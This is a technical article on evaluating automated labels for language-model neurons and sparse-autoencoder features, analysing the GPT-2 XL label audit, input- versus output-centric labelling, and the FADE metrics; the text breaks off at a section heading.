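Four months after OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, Huang and colleagues audited the labels that should have been the most reliable, those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. OpenAI had said that, according to GPT-4, such labels account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 of them, or 0.6% of the total. For comparison, Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10.

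The researchers drew 300 of the 1,700 labels at random. They treated each one as a strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on everything the label describes and on nothing else.

### Two sets of test sentences

Huang and colleagues tested whether a neuron fires on everything its label describes. They first prompted GPT-3.5 for 20 examples of one or two words each that fit the label. For the label "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful", "vital" and "neglect". They then used a second prompt to get a coherent sentence containing each example, such as "Financial planning is paramount for a secure future." Finally, they measured the neuron's activation on the example itself, taking the highest value if the example spanned several tokens.

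GPT-3.5 didn't follow these instructions perfectly. Its list for this label contains "crucial" twice, so it has only 19 different words. It also put the word at the start of three of the 20 sentences, despite the instruction not to.

To find out whether the neuron fires on anything else, the researchers searched a large corpus for token sequences that activate it, then asked GPT-3.5 which of these fit the label. In their example, the label is "color-related words" and the 20 sequences include "green", "phoenix", "opened" and "hawaii". GPT-3.5 accepted five of them ("green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue"), so the label doesn't explain why the neuron fires on the other 15.

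Only the sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote test the labels on generated text. The corpus search starts from the neuron's activations and uses natural text, with GPT-3.5 as a judge. The audit's precision (hit rate) therefore measures how well labels do on generated text, while its recall (coverage) also depends on the corpus search.

Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and judged over 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling and other properties of a word's form, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. For labels about these properties, the researchers used a regular expression to decide what fits. They also removed invalid and ambiguous sentences before computing any scores, so GPT-3.5's mistakes can't explain much of the results that follow.

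### What the labels got wrong

Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50 and average F1 was 0.56. The precision figure means that, on average, a neuron failed to fire on 36% of the examples of its label. With 300 labels, the standard error of the average precision is at most about three percentage points, so sampling error does not explain a failure rate this high.

The labels still fit their own neurons far better than they fit random ones. When the researchers paired labels with randomly chosen neurons, which almost never have activations above zero on the right words, F1 was 0.00. The real neurons' 64% therefore reflects a connection with their labels.

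The table shows some of the errors the researchers found, with a few sentences shortened:

| Label | Fires, as predicted | Fails to fire | Fires outside the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | a music class every Wednesday evening | Thursday is usually reserved for… | Philadelphia is where the Declaration… |
| years, specifically four-digit years | Castro took power in Cuba in 1959 | during re-entry in 2003 | We need to revamp the website |
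| the word "most" and words related to comparison | a singular event for most people | the most talented artist | Their hostility… was palpable |
| reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | They blamed themselves | She prepared herself | She gave the doorknob a twist |
| technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots | Raspberry Pi is a small, versatile… | Ubuntu is a user-friendly… | He obtained a restraining order |

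Some of these misses suggest a narrower label. The neuron for "most" fires on "most people" but not on "the most talented artist", so it may respond to "most" as a quantity but not in superlatives. Two sentences are too few to establish this, but more examples of both uses could test it.

When the researchers looked more closely at the neuron labeled "days of the week", they found that it misses days that don't follow the word "on", and that it also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on". This suggests that it responds to a grammatical pattern that days of the week happen to fit. If the table shows the same neuron, that pattern can't fully explain its behavior, because there it fires on "every Wednesday". The missed "Thursday" is also the first word of its sentence, so GPT-2 has no earlier words as context. But coming first doesn't by itself stop a neuron from firing, since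 "Raspberry Pi" also comes first in its sentence and activates its neuron.

Labels about form had higher precision than the rest (0.78 compared with 0.62). One likely reason is that a label such as "words beginning with 'w'" is less likely to omit a context that the neuron depends on.

Neurons fired on text outside their labels for several reasons. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels with this kind of error, and in at least six cases the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the label described. One neuron labelled "the word 'below' and phrases related to it" fired on "above". For another, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", the researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations were similarly distributed for both versions. It seems to respond to the size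 of a change, whether large or small, but GPT-4's label covered only small ones.

Opposites explain only a small share of these errors. In most cases, the neurons fired on words that were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent group, as we would expect from polysemantic neurons.

### Why a high simulation score allows these errors

A label can score at least 0.8 even when its neuron doesn't fire on a third of the examples. Huang and colleagues explain this with an imagined neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label describes is wrong.

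As with the invented "kitchen utensils" label, the top texts hide the mistake, so the simulation score can reveal it only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a fraction f of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of at least one such text among the five is

1 − (1 − f)⁵

which is close to 5f when f is small. A generated test set avoids this problem. A model that writes texts for "year 2000 and 2001" should use "2001" in about half of them, so f is 0.5:

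| Share of texts with "2001" | Chance of at least one in five |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (corpus) | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 (corpus) | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 (corpus) | 4.9% |
| 1 in 2 (generated) | 96.9% |

About ten of 20 generated texts would contain "2001". The neuron would not activate on any of those ten, so the measured precision would be about 50%, which is correct.

The formula slightly underestimates the simulation score's chance of exposing a wrong explanation, because years often appear together. One of the five top texts might mention both 2000 and 2001, and the simulator's wrong prediction for "2001" would then lower the score even if the random texts contained no years.

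But including text that exposes the mistake may not lower the score by much. Suppose each of the ten texts has 64 tokens, each top text contains "2000" once, and the simulator applies the label perfectly, predicting the same activation for either year. The correlation is 1 if "2001" never appears among the 640 tokens, 0.91 if it appears once, 0.84 if it appears twice, and 0.79, just below the audit's cut-off, if it appears three times. A researcher who saw a score of 0.91 would have no reason to suspect that half the label was wrong.

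Scoring with more random texts would help, but would take far more computation. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", a random sample needs about 3,000 texts to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The usual score uses ten texts, so this is 300 times as many, and GPT-4 would have to predict an activation for every token in them.

OpenAI's researchers knew that labels could be too broad. OpenAI credits Leo Gao, a researcher on the labelling project, with discovering the "don't stop" neuron in EleutherAI's example and first noticing the problem. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a later OpenAI paper, a label that covers every "stop" gets a high simulation score for this neuron because the score depends too much on recall. The paper calls precision "extremely expensive to evaluate" with GPT-4 as the simulator. Researchers can estimate precision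 with less computation by using generated text.

Selecting labels by score probably adds to the problem, as it does for SASC's winning labels. Some of the 1,700 labels will have reached 0.8 because their ten texts happened to suit them, and these labels should score lower on any new test, whether its texts are generated or natural.

### Testing several neurons together

A concept may be spread over several neurons, in which case one neuron would be an unreliable guide to it even if its label named the right concept. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested groups of neurons from the same layer. For each label, they chose the N neurons whose labels were closest to it in meaning, then trained a linear probe on extra sentences. The probe predicts that a text fits the label when

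w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b > 0

where the a's are the neurons' activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For comparison, they trained probes on randomly chosen neurons:

| Neurons | F1, chosen by label | F1, random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

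F1 rises as the probe gets more neurons, but the advantage of choosing them by label almost disappears. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a small group already includes most of the relevant neurons. Another possible explanation is that a trained probe can extract some information about a concept from almost any 16 neurons. Either way, the result for 16 neurons is poor evidence that the labels are right.

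An F1 of 0.69 is also only slightly above a trivial baseline if half the test sentences fit the label. A probe that marked every sentence as fitting would then have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The firing threshold of zero favors the labels on precision, since even a very weak response to "Thursday" would count as a success. A higher threshold could only lower the 64% precision. But the zero threshold can also lower recall by counting weak activations as misses. A neuron that outputs 8 on days of the week and 0.1 on "Philadelphia" would get an error for "Philadelphia", although OpenAI claimed only that high-scoring labels cover most of the top activations.

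The zero threshold is probably not the main reason for the low scores. The probe on a single neuron learns only a weight and a constant, so it amounts to a threshold fitted to that neuron, though it can also reverse the direction. This raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.60. The researchers trained the probe to capture as much information as possible about whether a text fits, not to maximize F1, so a threshold chosen for F1 might do somewhat better.

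The recall figure has a more serious problem, because it depends on how many corpus sentences the researchers added to the generated ones, and they don't report that number. Suppose a label has 20 generated sentences and the neuron fires on 64% of them, or 12.8 on average. If m corpus sentences activate the neuron but don't fit the label, then

recall = 12.8 / (12.8 + m)

The same label and neuron can then get very different scores:

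| Corpus sentences outside the label | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 0.68 |
| 13 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 20 | 39% | 0.48 |
| 40 | 24% | 0.35 |

Corpus sentences that fit the label would raise both precision and recall if the researchers kept them in the test set, because the neuron fires on all of them by design. The reported recall of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that these labels describe half of the natural text that activates their neurons. Estimating that share would require taking a random sample of activating texts from the corpus and counting how many fit. The F1 of 0.56 has the same problem because it is calculated partly from recall. The precision of 0.64 is the easiest of the audit's main figures to interpret.

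Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between a label's F1 and its simulation score. It would be a mistake to conclude that the simulation score is useless, because every label in the audit scored at least 0.8. Correlations shrink when one of the variables can hardly vary. If the correlation over all neurons is r, and the scores in the sample have u times the standard deviation of the scores over all neurons, the expected correlation in the sample is

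ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes a linear relation with even scatter. If r were 0.5 and u were 0.2, the correlation in the sample would be only 0.11. Noise in either score would bring it closer to zero.

With 300 labels, the 95% confidence interval around −0.1 runs from about −0.21 to 0.01. The audit therefore gives no reason to trust a label that scores 0.95 more than one that scores 0.82. It doesn't show whether either is better than a label that scores 0.2, because it included no such labels.

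Vague wording makes precision harder to judge. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", or a variant of it, as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Here "related food items" might mean all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Many other labels name a general class and then a specific one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It isn't clear whether a neuron with this label should fire on a question mark. If GPT-3.5 writes examples for the general class, a neuron that responds only to the specific one will have low precision.

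The labels in the table would still fail on a stricter reading, though. Ubuntu is a version of Linux and 2003 is a four-digit year, so both fit even the specific part of their labels. Huang and colleagues regard vagueness as a drawback of natural language and suggest that explanations in a programming language might be better. Such an explanation would at least make clear which text fits it, although it could still be wrong about the neuron.

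The audit tested labels that an early version of GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for the neurons of a 2019 model. Huang and colleagues warn against applying its results directly to other architectures. The results would also be a poor guide to newer labels or to SAE features, which are meant to be less polysemantic. The simulation score's weakness is more general because it comes from the choice of test texts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still lists the score's dependence on recall among the problems in evaluating SAE features.

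### Firing on a concept and using it

A neuron that fires on exactly the right texts might still have no effect on what the model does with the concept. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping activations. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year in a form that the model uses, giving them the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers tested several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together account for about 80,000 of GPT-4's labels, and they did not require these labels to have a simulation score of 0.8. On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4's labels and scores ranked highest for a concept changed the answer about as often as swapping the same number of random neurons. The labels beat chance only for numbers. Swapping neurons that the researchers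 chose because their activations closely tracked the concept had a much larger effect, so the method can detect neurons that affect the answer. But these effects came from large groups, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. A label that passes a generation test may therefore accurately describe when a neuron fires and still be useless to someone who wants to edit the model.

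## Comparing labels from inputs with labels from outputs

A neuron or feature can be described by the texts that activate it or by how its activation changes what the model writes next. Most labels describe only the texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also made labels from the effect on output, and they tested every kind of label on both sides. Their input test is a generation test, and it covers far more labels than the audit of GPT-2 XL:

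| Model | Sample |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,160 SAE features |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,560 SAE features |
| GPT-2 small | 2,880 SAE features |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2,560 neurons |

Some of the SAE features come from the MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons. The rest come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

### How the labels were made

The standard labels come from top-activating texts, as in OpenAI's pipeline. For SAE features, the researchers took these labels from Neuronpedia. On a sample of 1,080 features, labels they made themselves passed the input test about as often as Neuronpedia's (48% compared with 46%). For the Llama neurons, they made one set of labels themselves and took another from the research lab Transluce, which had written several labels per neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score.

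The second method, vocabulary projection, needs no text at all. A language model has a matrix W that converts its internal activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next. Each feature adds a direction v to the internal activity when it is active. Applying the matrix to this direction gives

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before W. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses most. GPT-4o mini reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a label.

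The third method, token change, directly measures a feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers run 32 random prompts through the model, first normally and then with the feature held at a high value, and average the change in each token's score. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the top and bottom 20 tokens.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the MLP features in Gemma 2 2B, vocabulary projection takes about 140 times less computation than top-activating texts, and token change about 390 times less. Both output methods also work for features that no text in a corpus has activated.

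A label based on a feature's inputs can differ a lot from one based on its outputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper, describes a Gemma feature that fires most strongly on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". The feature promotes tokens such as "week", "day" and "year", so it probably makes phrases such as "election year" more likely. The label from top-activating texts covers only political events and milestones, and the one from vocabulary projection covers only measurements of time.

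The researchers also combined all three methods in two ways. They either gave GPT-4o mini the texts and token lists together and asked for one label, or joined the three finished labels end to end.

### Pass rates on the input test

A label passes if the neuron's mean activation is higher on Gemini 1.5 Pro's five fitting sentences than on its five neutral ones. The prompt makes this a fairly easy test. Under its instructions, Gemini should write literal fitting sentences that include words from the label, and it can skip any part of the label it is less confident about. The neutral sentences must be completely unrelated to the label. The label "days of the week" could therefore easily pass for a neuron that fires on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

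These are the pass rates, with 95% margins of error below three points:

| Neurons or features | Top texts | Vocabulary projection | Token change | All three, one label | All three, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, neurons | 85.6% | 71.2% | 74.0% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Llama, MLP SAE | 56.4% | 20.2% | 25.4% | 62.7% | 39.1% |
| Llama, residual SAE | 30.3% | 18.2% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 28.5% |
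| Gemma, MLP SAE | 50.4% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 55.7% | 31.6% |
| Gemma, residual SAE | 56.6% | 50.1% | 44.7% | 66.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, MLP SAE | 39.7% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 50.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-2, residual SAE | 44.4% | 23.7% | 25.4% | 60.4% | 42.4% |

Labels from top-activating texts did better than either kind of output label in every row. This is unsurprising, since the test measures how well a label describes what activates the feature, and only those labels come from activating texts.

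Transluce's labels for the Llama neurons did best, at 89.8%. This is some evidence that choosing between candidate labels by simulation score helps, even though the score didn't predict F1 among the high-scoring labels in the 2023 audit. But Transluce's process was more complex overall, so the selection step may not explain the whole gain of about four points.

In the table, neurons also seem much easier to label than SAE features, at least partly because of the pass rule. It would be strange if they really were easier, because researchers train SAEs to find features that are less polysemantic than neurons.

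### Why a random label passes more often on a neuron

Suppose we give a neuron and an SAE feature labels that have nothing to do with them. The ten sentences might produce these invented activations:

| | Five fitting sentences | Mean | Five neutral sentences | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 0.42, 0.31, 0.55, 0.38, 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.29, 0.51, 0.44 | 0.40 | pass |
| SAE feature | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | fail |

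The neuron's label passes by luck. There are 252 ways to divide the neuron's ten activations into two groups of five, and exactly half of them pass, because swapping the groups always turns a pass into a fail and no division of these numbers gives a tie. A random label on a neuron with continuous activations should pass about 50% of the time, as long as the two groups of sentences are otherwise alike. If the fitting sentences tend to be longer, the rate will probably be higher, because each sentence's highest value comes from more tokens.

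The SAE feature fails because zero is not greater than zero. Such ties are common by design. The Gemma SAEs set any activation below a threshold to zero, and the Llama and GPT-2 SAEs keep only the strongest features on each token. If a feature fires on a share q of unrelated sentences, the chance that a random label passes is

(1 − (1 − q)¹⁰) / 2

because the label always fails when all ten sentences are silent, and otherwise either group is equally likely to have the higher mean:

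| Share of unrelated sentences that activate the feature | Chance that a random label passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 32.6% |
| 100% | 50% |

The published results fit this account. Output labels for GPT-2's MLP features passed only about 6% of the time, far less often than random labels would pass on neurons. It's hard to explain such a low rate unless most of those features didn't activate on any of the ten sentences.

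Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a chance level for their output test but not for this one. We can make a rough correction by assuming that a share k of the labels always pass and that the rest pass at the chance rate c. If p is the observed pass rate, then

p = k + (1 − k)c

k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

For the Llama neurons, c is about 50%. For the MLP features of the Llama base model, 5% is a plausible guess, which corresponds to features that fire on about 1% of unrelated sentences:

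| Labels | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Transluce | 89.8% | 80% |
| Neurons, top texts | 85.6% | 71% |
| Neurons, vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 42% |
| MLP SAE features, top texts | 56.4% | 54% |
| MLP SAE features, vocabulary projection | 20.2% | 16% |

For top-text labels, correcting for chance shrinks the gap between neurons and SAE features from 29 points to 17. This is an inference from the pass rule, and the exact size depends on the guess for c. Comparisons between labelling methods on the same neurons or features are safer, because every method has roughly the same chance level. But the high chance level for neurons makes the differences between methods look smaller. On the Llama neurons, the correction widens the gap between top texts and vocabulary projection from 14 points to 29.

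Even the corrected gap doesn't show that neurons are easier to label, because a label can pass on a neuron with a very weak effect. If activations follow a normal distribution and the fitting sentences raise the average by d standard deviations, the probability of a pass is

Φ(d√(5/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d at two thirds, about 85% of labels would pass, which is close to the observed rate for top texts. The pass rate could therefore be this high even if no label described its neuron well. An equally weak effect on an SAE feature might never reach the point where the feature outputs anything above zero.

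Counting ties as half a win would remove the difference in chance levels. AUC, a common score for classifiers, does this when measuring how often a randomly chosen fitting text activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control text. A random label should therefore score about 0.5 on a neuron or an SAE feature. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which proposes a labelling method for features with several meanings, reports AUC and compares its labels with those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

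### Whether longer labels pass more easily

The single label written from all three sources passed more often than the top-text label in every row of the results, by up to 16 points. One possible reason is that the token lists contain information about what activates the feature. Another is that the combined labels are longer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative label may make the writing model more likely to include at least one activating token.

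The pass rule would magnify any such advantage for SAE features. If a feature doesn't activate on the neutral sentences, one activating sentence out of five is enough to pass. If each sentence has a 10% chance of activating the feature, the label passes 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). At 15%, it passes 56% of the time. A small improvement in the label could therefore look like a large one. A pass is also weak evidence that an SAE label is right. A failure usually means that none of the five sentences activated the feature.

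Length alone can't explain the results, though. The joined labels contain the whole top-text label plus two others, yet they passed less often than the top-text label alone in six of the seven rows. The added labels probably led Gemini to write about things that the feature promotes but doesn't respond to. For the Gemma feature for events, that would mean sentences about weekends. Asking for a longer label based only on the top-activating texts would be a better check on length.

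### Predicting the effect on output

In the output test, the researchers amplify a feature while the model continues short prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini reads the label and the three sets of text and picks the set that best matches the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

On the Llama neurons, the ranking of the methods reversed:

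| Labels for Llama neurons | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top texts, Transluce | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Top texts | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Token change | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 45.8% |

The top-text labels were barely better than guessing at predicting what the neurons do. Even the best labels were right less than half the time, so part of the problem may be that amplifying these neurons has no clear effect on the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers are harder to steer because they change the residual stream only gradually.

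Vocabulary projection beat top texts on the output test for only four of the seven groups of neurons and features, and it did clearly worse for Llama's residual features (64.2% compared with 71.8%). *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* therefore overstates the result when it says that output methods are consistently better on this test.

Labels from inputs and labels from outputs often overlap. The researchers compared top-text and vocabulary-projection labels for 100 Gemma features, considering only labels that passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output label was a broader version of the input label. In another 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, such as events and time. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Because of the selection for labels that passed both tests,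 the share of unrelated pairs could well be higher among features in general.

Six graduate students also rated labels for 100 Gemma features. Their ratings broadly agreed with the automated tests. Top-text labels described inputs better, vocabulary projection described effects better, and the combined label was best at both. The input ratings are weaker support because the students compared the labels with the same data that the top-text labels came from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the result towards those labels.

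## FADE: separating a vague label from a badly matched feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test doesn't show why an SAE label fails. The label may describe the wrong thing, or be roughly right but too vague for a model to write activating text from it. Puri and colleagues designed FADE to tell such cases apart. It gives each label four scores, only one of which uses text written to fit the label.

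### The four scores

That score is clarity, FADE's generation test. A language model writes texts from the label alone, and clarity measures how reliably they activate the feature more strongly than natural text does. Puri and colleagues sent the model 15 requests per label and removed duplicates. Their control was the whole evaluation corpus of 5.4 million sentences, some of which will fit the label.

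The prompt calls for texts that vary in style, tone, length and structure and need not state the concept explicitly. This makes the test harder than Gur-Arieh and colleagues' version, which requires literal sentences containing words from the label. It may be too hard for features that respond to a particular word, since a text can be about trouble without containing the word "trouble".

Responsiveness and purity use natural text. The language model rates 500 sentences from the corpus, giving each one 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. Responsiveness measures whether the sentences that fit the label activate the feature more than those that don't. Purity measures what share of the strongly activating sentences fit the label, averaged over many activation thresholds. The fourth score, faithfulness, measures whether changing the feature's activation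 changes how much of the labelled concept appears in the model's output.

Responsiveness and purity depend on the model's ratings, which are least reliable in borderline cases. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the sentences that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but on only 45% of those it rated 1. Clarity needs no ratings because the generated texts are assumed to fit the label.

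### Calculating clarity

To calculate clarity, we compare every generated text with every natural one. If P is the share of these pairs in which the generated text has the higher activation, then

clarity = 2P − 1

A score of 1 means that every generated text activates the feature more than every natural text, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

One of Puri and colleagues' examples is a feature that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt" but has the label "belt". Suppose a model writes four texts from this label, with these invented activations:

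| Generated text | Highest activation |
|---|---|
| He bought a brown leather belt. | 0 |
| Her seat belt locked when the car braked. | 0 |
| With two novels under her belt, she began a third. | 8.2 |
| The judo teacher wore a black belt. | 0 |

Suppose also that there are five natural sentences, four with an activation of 0 and one with 1.5, which makes 20 pairs. The sentence about novels wins all five of its pairs. Each of the other three sentences loses to the 1.5 and ties with the four zeros, which makes three losses and 12 ties in total.

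The published formula counts only strict wins, so P is 5/20, or 25%. This is far below the chance level of 50%, even though the generated texts won more pairs than they lost. A feature that stayed at zero on all the texts would have a P of 0, which is as far from chance as a perfect label's score. Counting each tie as half a win fixes this. P is then (5 + 6)/20, or 55%, clarity is 0.10, and a feature that never fires gets a clarity of 0. P is the same quantity as AUC, and standard AUC software counts ties this way. FADE's code probably does too.

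On that assumption, clarity is easy to interpret for SAE features. If a feature fires on a share h of the generated texts and on almost no natural text, the generated text wins a share h of the pairs and ties in the rest:

P = h + (1 − h)/2

clarity = 2P − 1 = h

Clarity is then the hit rate with a firing threshold of zero. If the feature also fires on some of the natural text, clarity is usually a little lower than the hit rate.

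### Why "belt" looks right on natural text

The label "belt" gets a low clarity score because most text about belts doesn't contain the idiom. But it scores well on responsiveness and purity, partly because of how FADE chooses natural sentences. Of the 500 sentences, 50 come from those that activate the feature most. The other 450 come from four bands of the activation range, from weak to strong.

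Suppose that one sentence in 5,000 contains "belt" and that a fifth of these use the idiom. The corpus would then contain over 200 sentences with the idiom, enough to fill the 50 places for top-activating text. The other 450 sentences would probably not contain "belt" at all, since the expected number that do is only about 0.1. Responsiveness would therefore be close to 1, because nearly every sampled sentence that fits the label would activate the feature. Purity would also be close to 1, since the sampled sentences that strongly activate the feature would nearly all fit the label. The usual simulation score has the same weakness.

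Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. One feature's label described the token "self" in object-oriented programming. The feature had a responsiveness of 0.93 and a purity of 0.81, but it fired on only some instances of "self", and the label didn't specify which. Another label covered the word "make" in all its forms and expressions, although the feature seemed to fire only in a specific context.

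Different combinations of scores suggest different problems:

| Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | high | The label is roughly right but too vague |
| high | high | low | The label covers only some of what activates the feature |
| low | low | low | The label is wrong, or the feature has no clear pattern |

The last row can also result from a gap in the corpus. One feature responds to line breaks, but splitting the corpus into single sentences had removed them. The explainer received only unrelated text and produced the label "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". Neuronpedia's label, "function definitions in a programming context", was wrong too. A low responsiveness score means little for such a feature, because the natural sentences contain nothing that should activate it.

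### How Neuronpedia's labels scored

Puri and colleagues scored Neuronpedia's labels for two sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google's collection for Gemma 2. Both apply to layer 20 of the 2B model, but one has about 16,000 features and the other about 65,000. The researchers also generated their own label for each feature by showing an explainer model 15 sentences drawn at random from the 1,000 that activated the feature most strongly.

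| Labels | Features in SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16K | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16K | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Neuronpedia | 65K | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65K | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Clarity is the lowest of the three scores in every row. If clarity is close to the hit rate, texts written from Neuronpedia's labels failed to activate the feature about half the time for the smaller SAE and about two thirds of the time for the larger one.

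When an SAE grows from 16K to 65K features, the clarity of Neuronpedia's labels falls by about a third, but responsiveness and purity barely change. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, so text generated from a slightly inaccurate label would still activate a feature in the small SAE but not in the large one. A larger SAE might, for example, have separate features for different uses of "belt". But the labels may not be the only cause, since Tian and colleagues found that features in larger SAEs are also less sensitive in a test that uses no labels.

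A simple baseline did about as well on clarity as Neuronpedia's labels (0.42 compared with 0.43 for the smaller SAE). It uses a standard statistic called TF-IDF to list words that are frequent in a feature's top texts but rare elsewhere. These word lists had higher responsiveness than Neuronpedia's labels (0.72 compared with 0.67) but lower purity (0.53 compared with 0.60). A list of words is a poor explanation, but it gives the model that writes the texts the exact words to use.

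The researchers also used their labelling method on ordinary neurons in the same layer:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE features (16K) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The SAE features have higher purity, as we would expect if they are less polysemantic. They have lower clarity, from which Puri and colleagues conclude that it is harder to write precise labels for them. This is plausible, but a neuron can score well with only a moderate shift in activation, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test. If activations follow a normal distribution, a neuron reaches a clarity of 0.67 when the generated texts raise its activation by about 1.4 standard deviations. To reach the same clarity, an SAE feature has to fire on about two thirds of the texts.

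Clarity for neurons also varied by layer. It was 0.60 in layer 3, 0.44 in layer 12 and 0.59 in layer 25. The researchers inspected 50 random features and found that those in layer 12 were highly polysemantic.

### Better explainers and more examples

A stronger explainer writes better labels. For the smaller SAE, the scores were:

| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
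| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The smallest model often failed to follow the required format, which accounts for some of its low scores. The gains are modest from the 3B model upwards.

Increasing the number of activating sentences from 5 to 50 also helped a little, raising clarity from 0.56 to 0.60 for SAE features and from 0.63 to 0.69 for neurons. Adding five worked examples of good labels to the prompt raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.60, but going from five to 20 added only 0.01. Giving the explainer activations as numbers rather than marking the strongest tokens with brackets raised clarity by 0.02, which was not statistically significant.

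None of these changes raised clarity above 0.61 for SAE features. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it instructs the explainer to use very few words and concentrate on the activating tokens, "ignoring broader sentence context unless absolutely necessary". An explainer following these instructions could easily reduce "under someone's belt" to "belt". It also receives only sentences that activate the feature, so it has no evidence that "leather belt" does not activate it. A better model might detect that "under" appears in every example, but five more examples of the idiom would add little information.

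### High simulation scores and low purity

Puri and colleagues also checked whether labels with high simulation scores do well on FADE. They used Transluce's labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The top 10% by simulation score had only slightly higher clarity than the labels as a whole, and their purity was lower. This comparison wasn't possible in the 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL, which included only high-scoring labels.

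The drop in purity is surprising, since the usual simulation score mostly reflects coverage. This may be because the score rewards labels that closely fit the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, even if they miss most of those that activate it less.

For example, Transluce's label for neuron 5183 in layer 19 is about names with specific formatting, including "Bryson", "Bryony" and "Brianna", and it had a simulation score of 0.77. Clarity and responsiveness were also high, because such names activate the neuron. But purity was close to zero, because the neuron also fires on the word "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in computer code, which the label doesn't include.

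Puri and colleagues' own label for this neuron was "Presence and significance of the word 'is'". It had lower clarity and much higher purity than the other label, and they argue that it is the more accurate of the two. But it leaves out the names and the code, so calling it accurate would be an overstatement.

Purity is also biased towards labels for common words. A label unrelated to a neuron gets an average purity equal to the share of the rated sentences that it fits, and "is" appears in many English sentences. Some of this label's advantage may therefore have nothing to do with the neuron.

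### Giving a feature several labels

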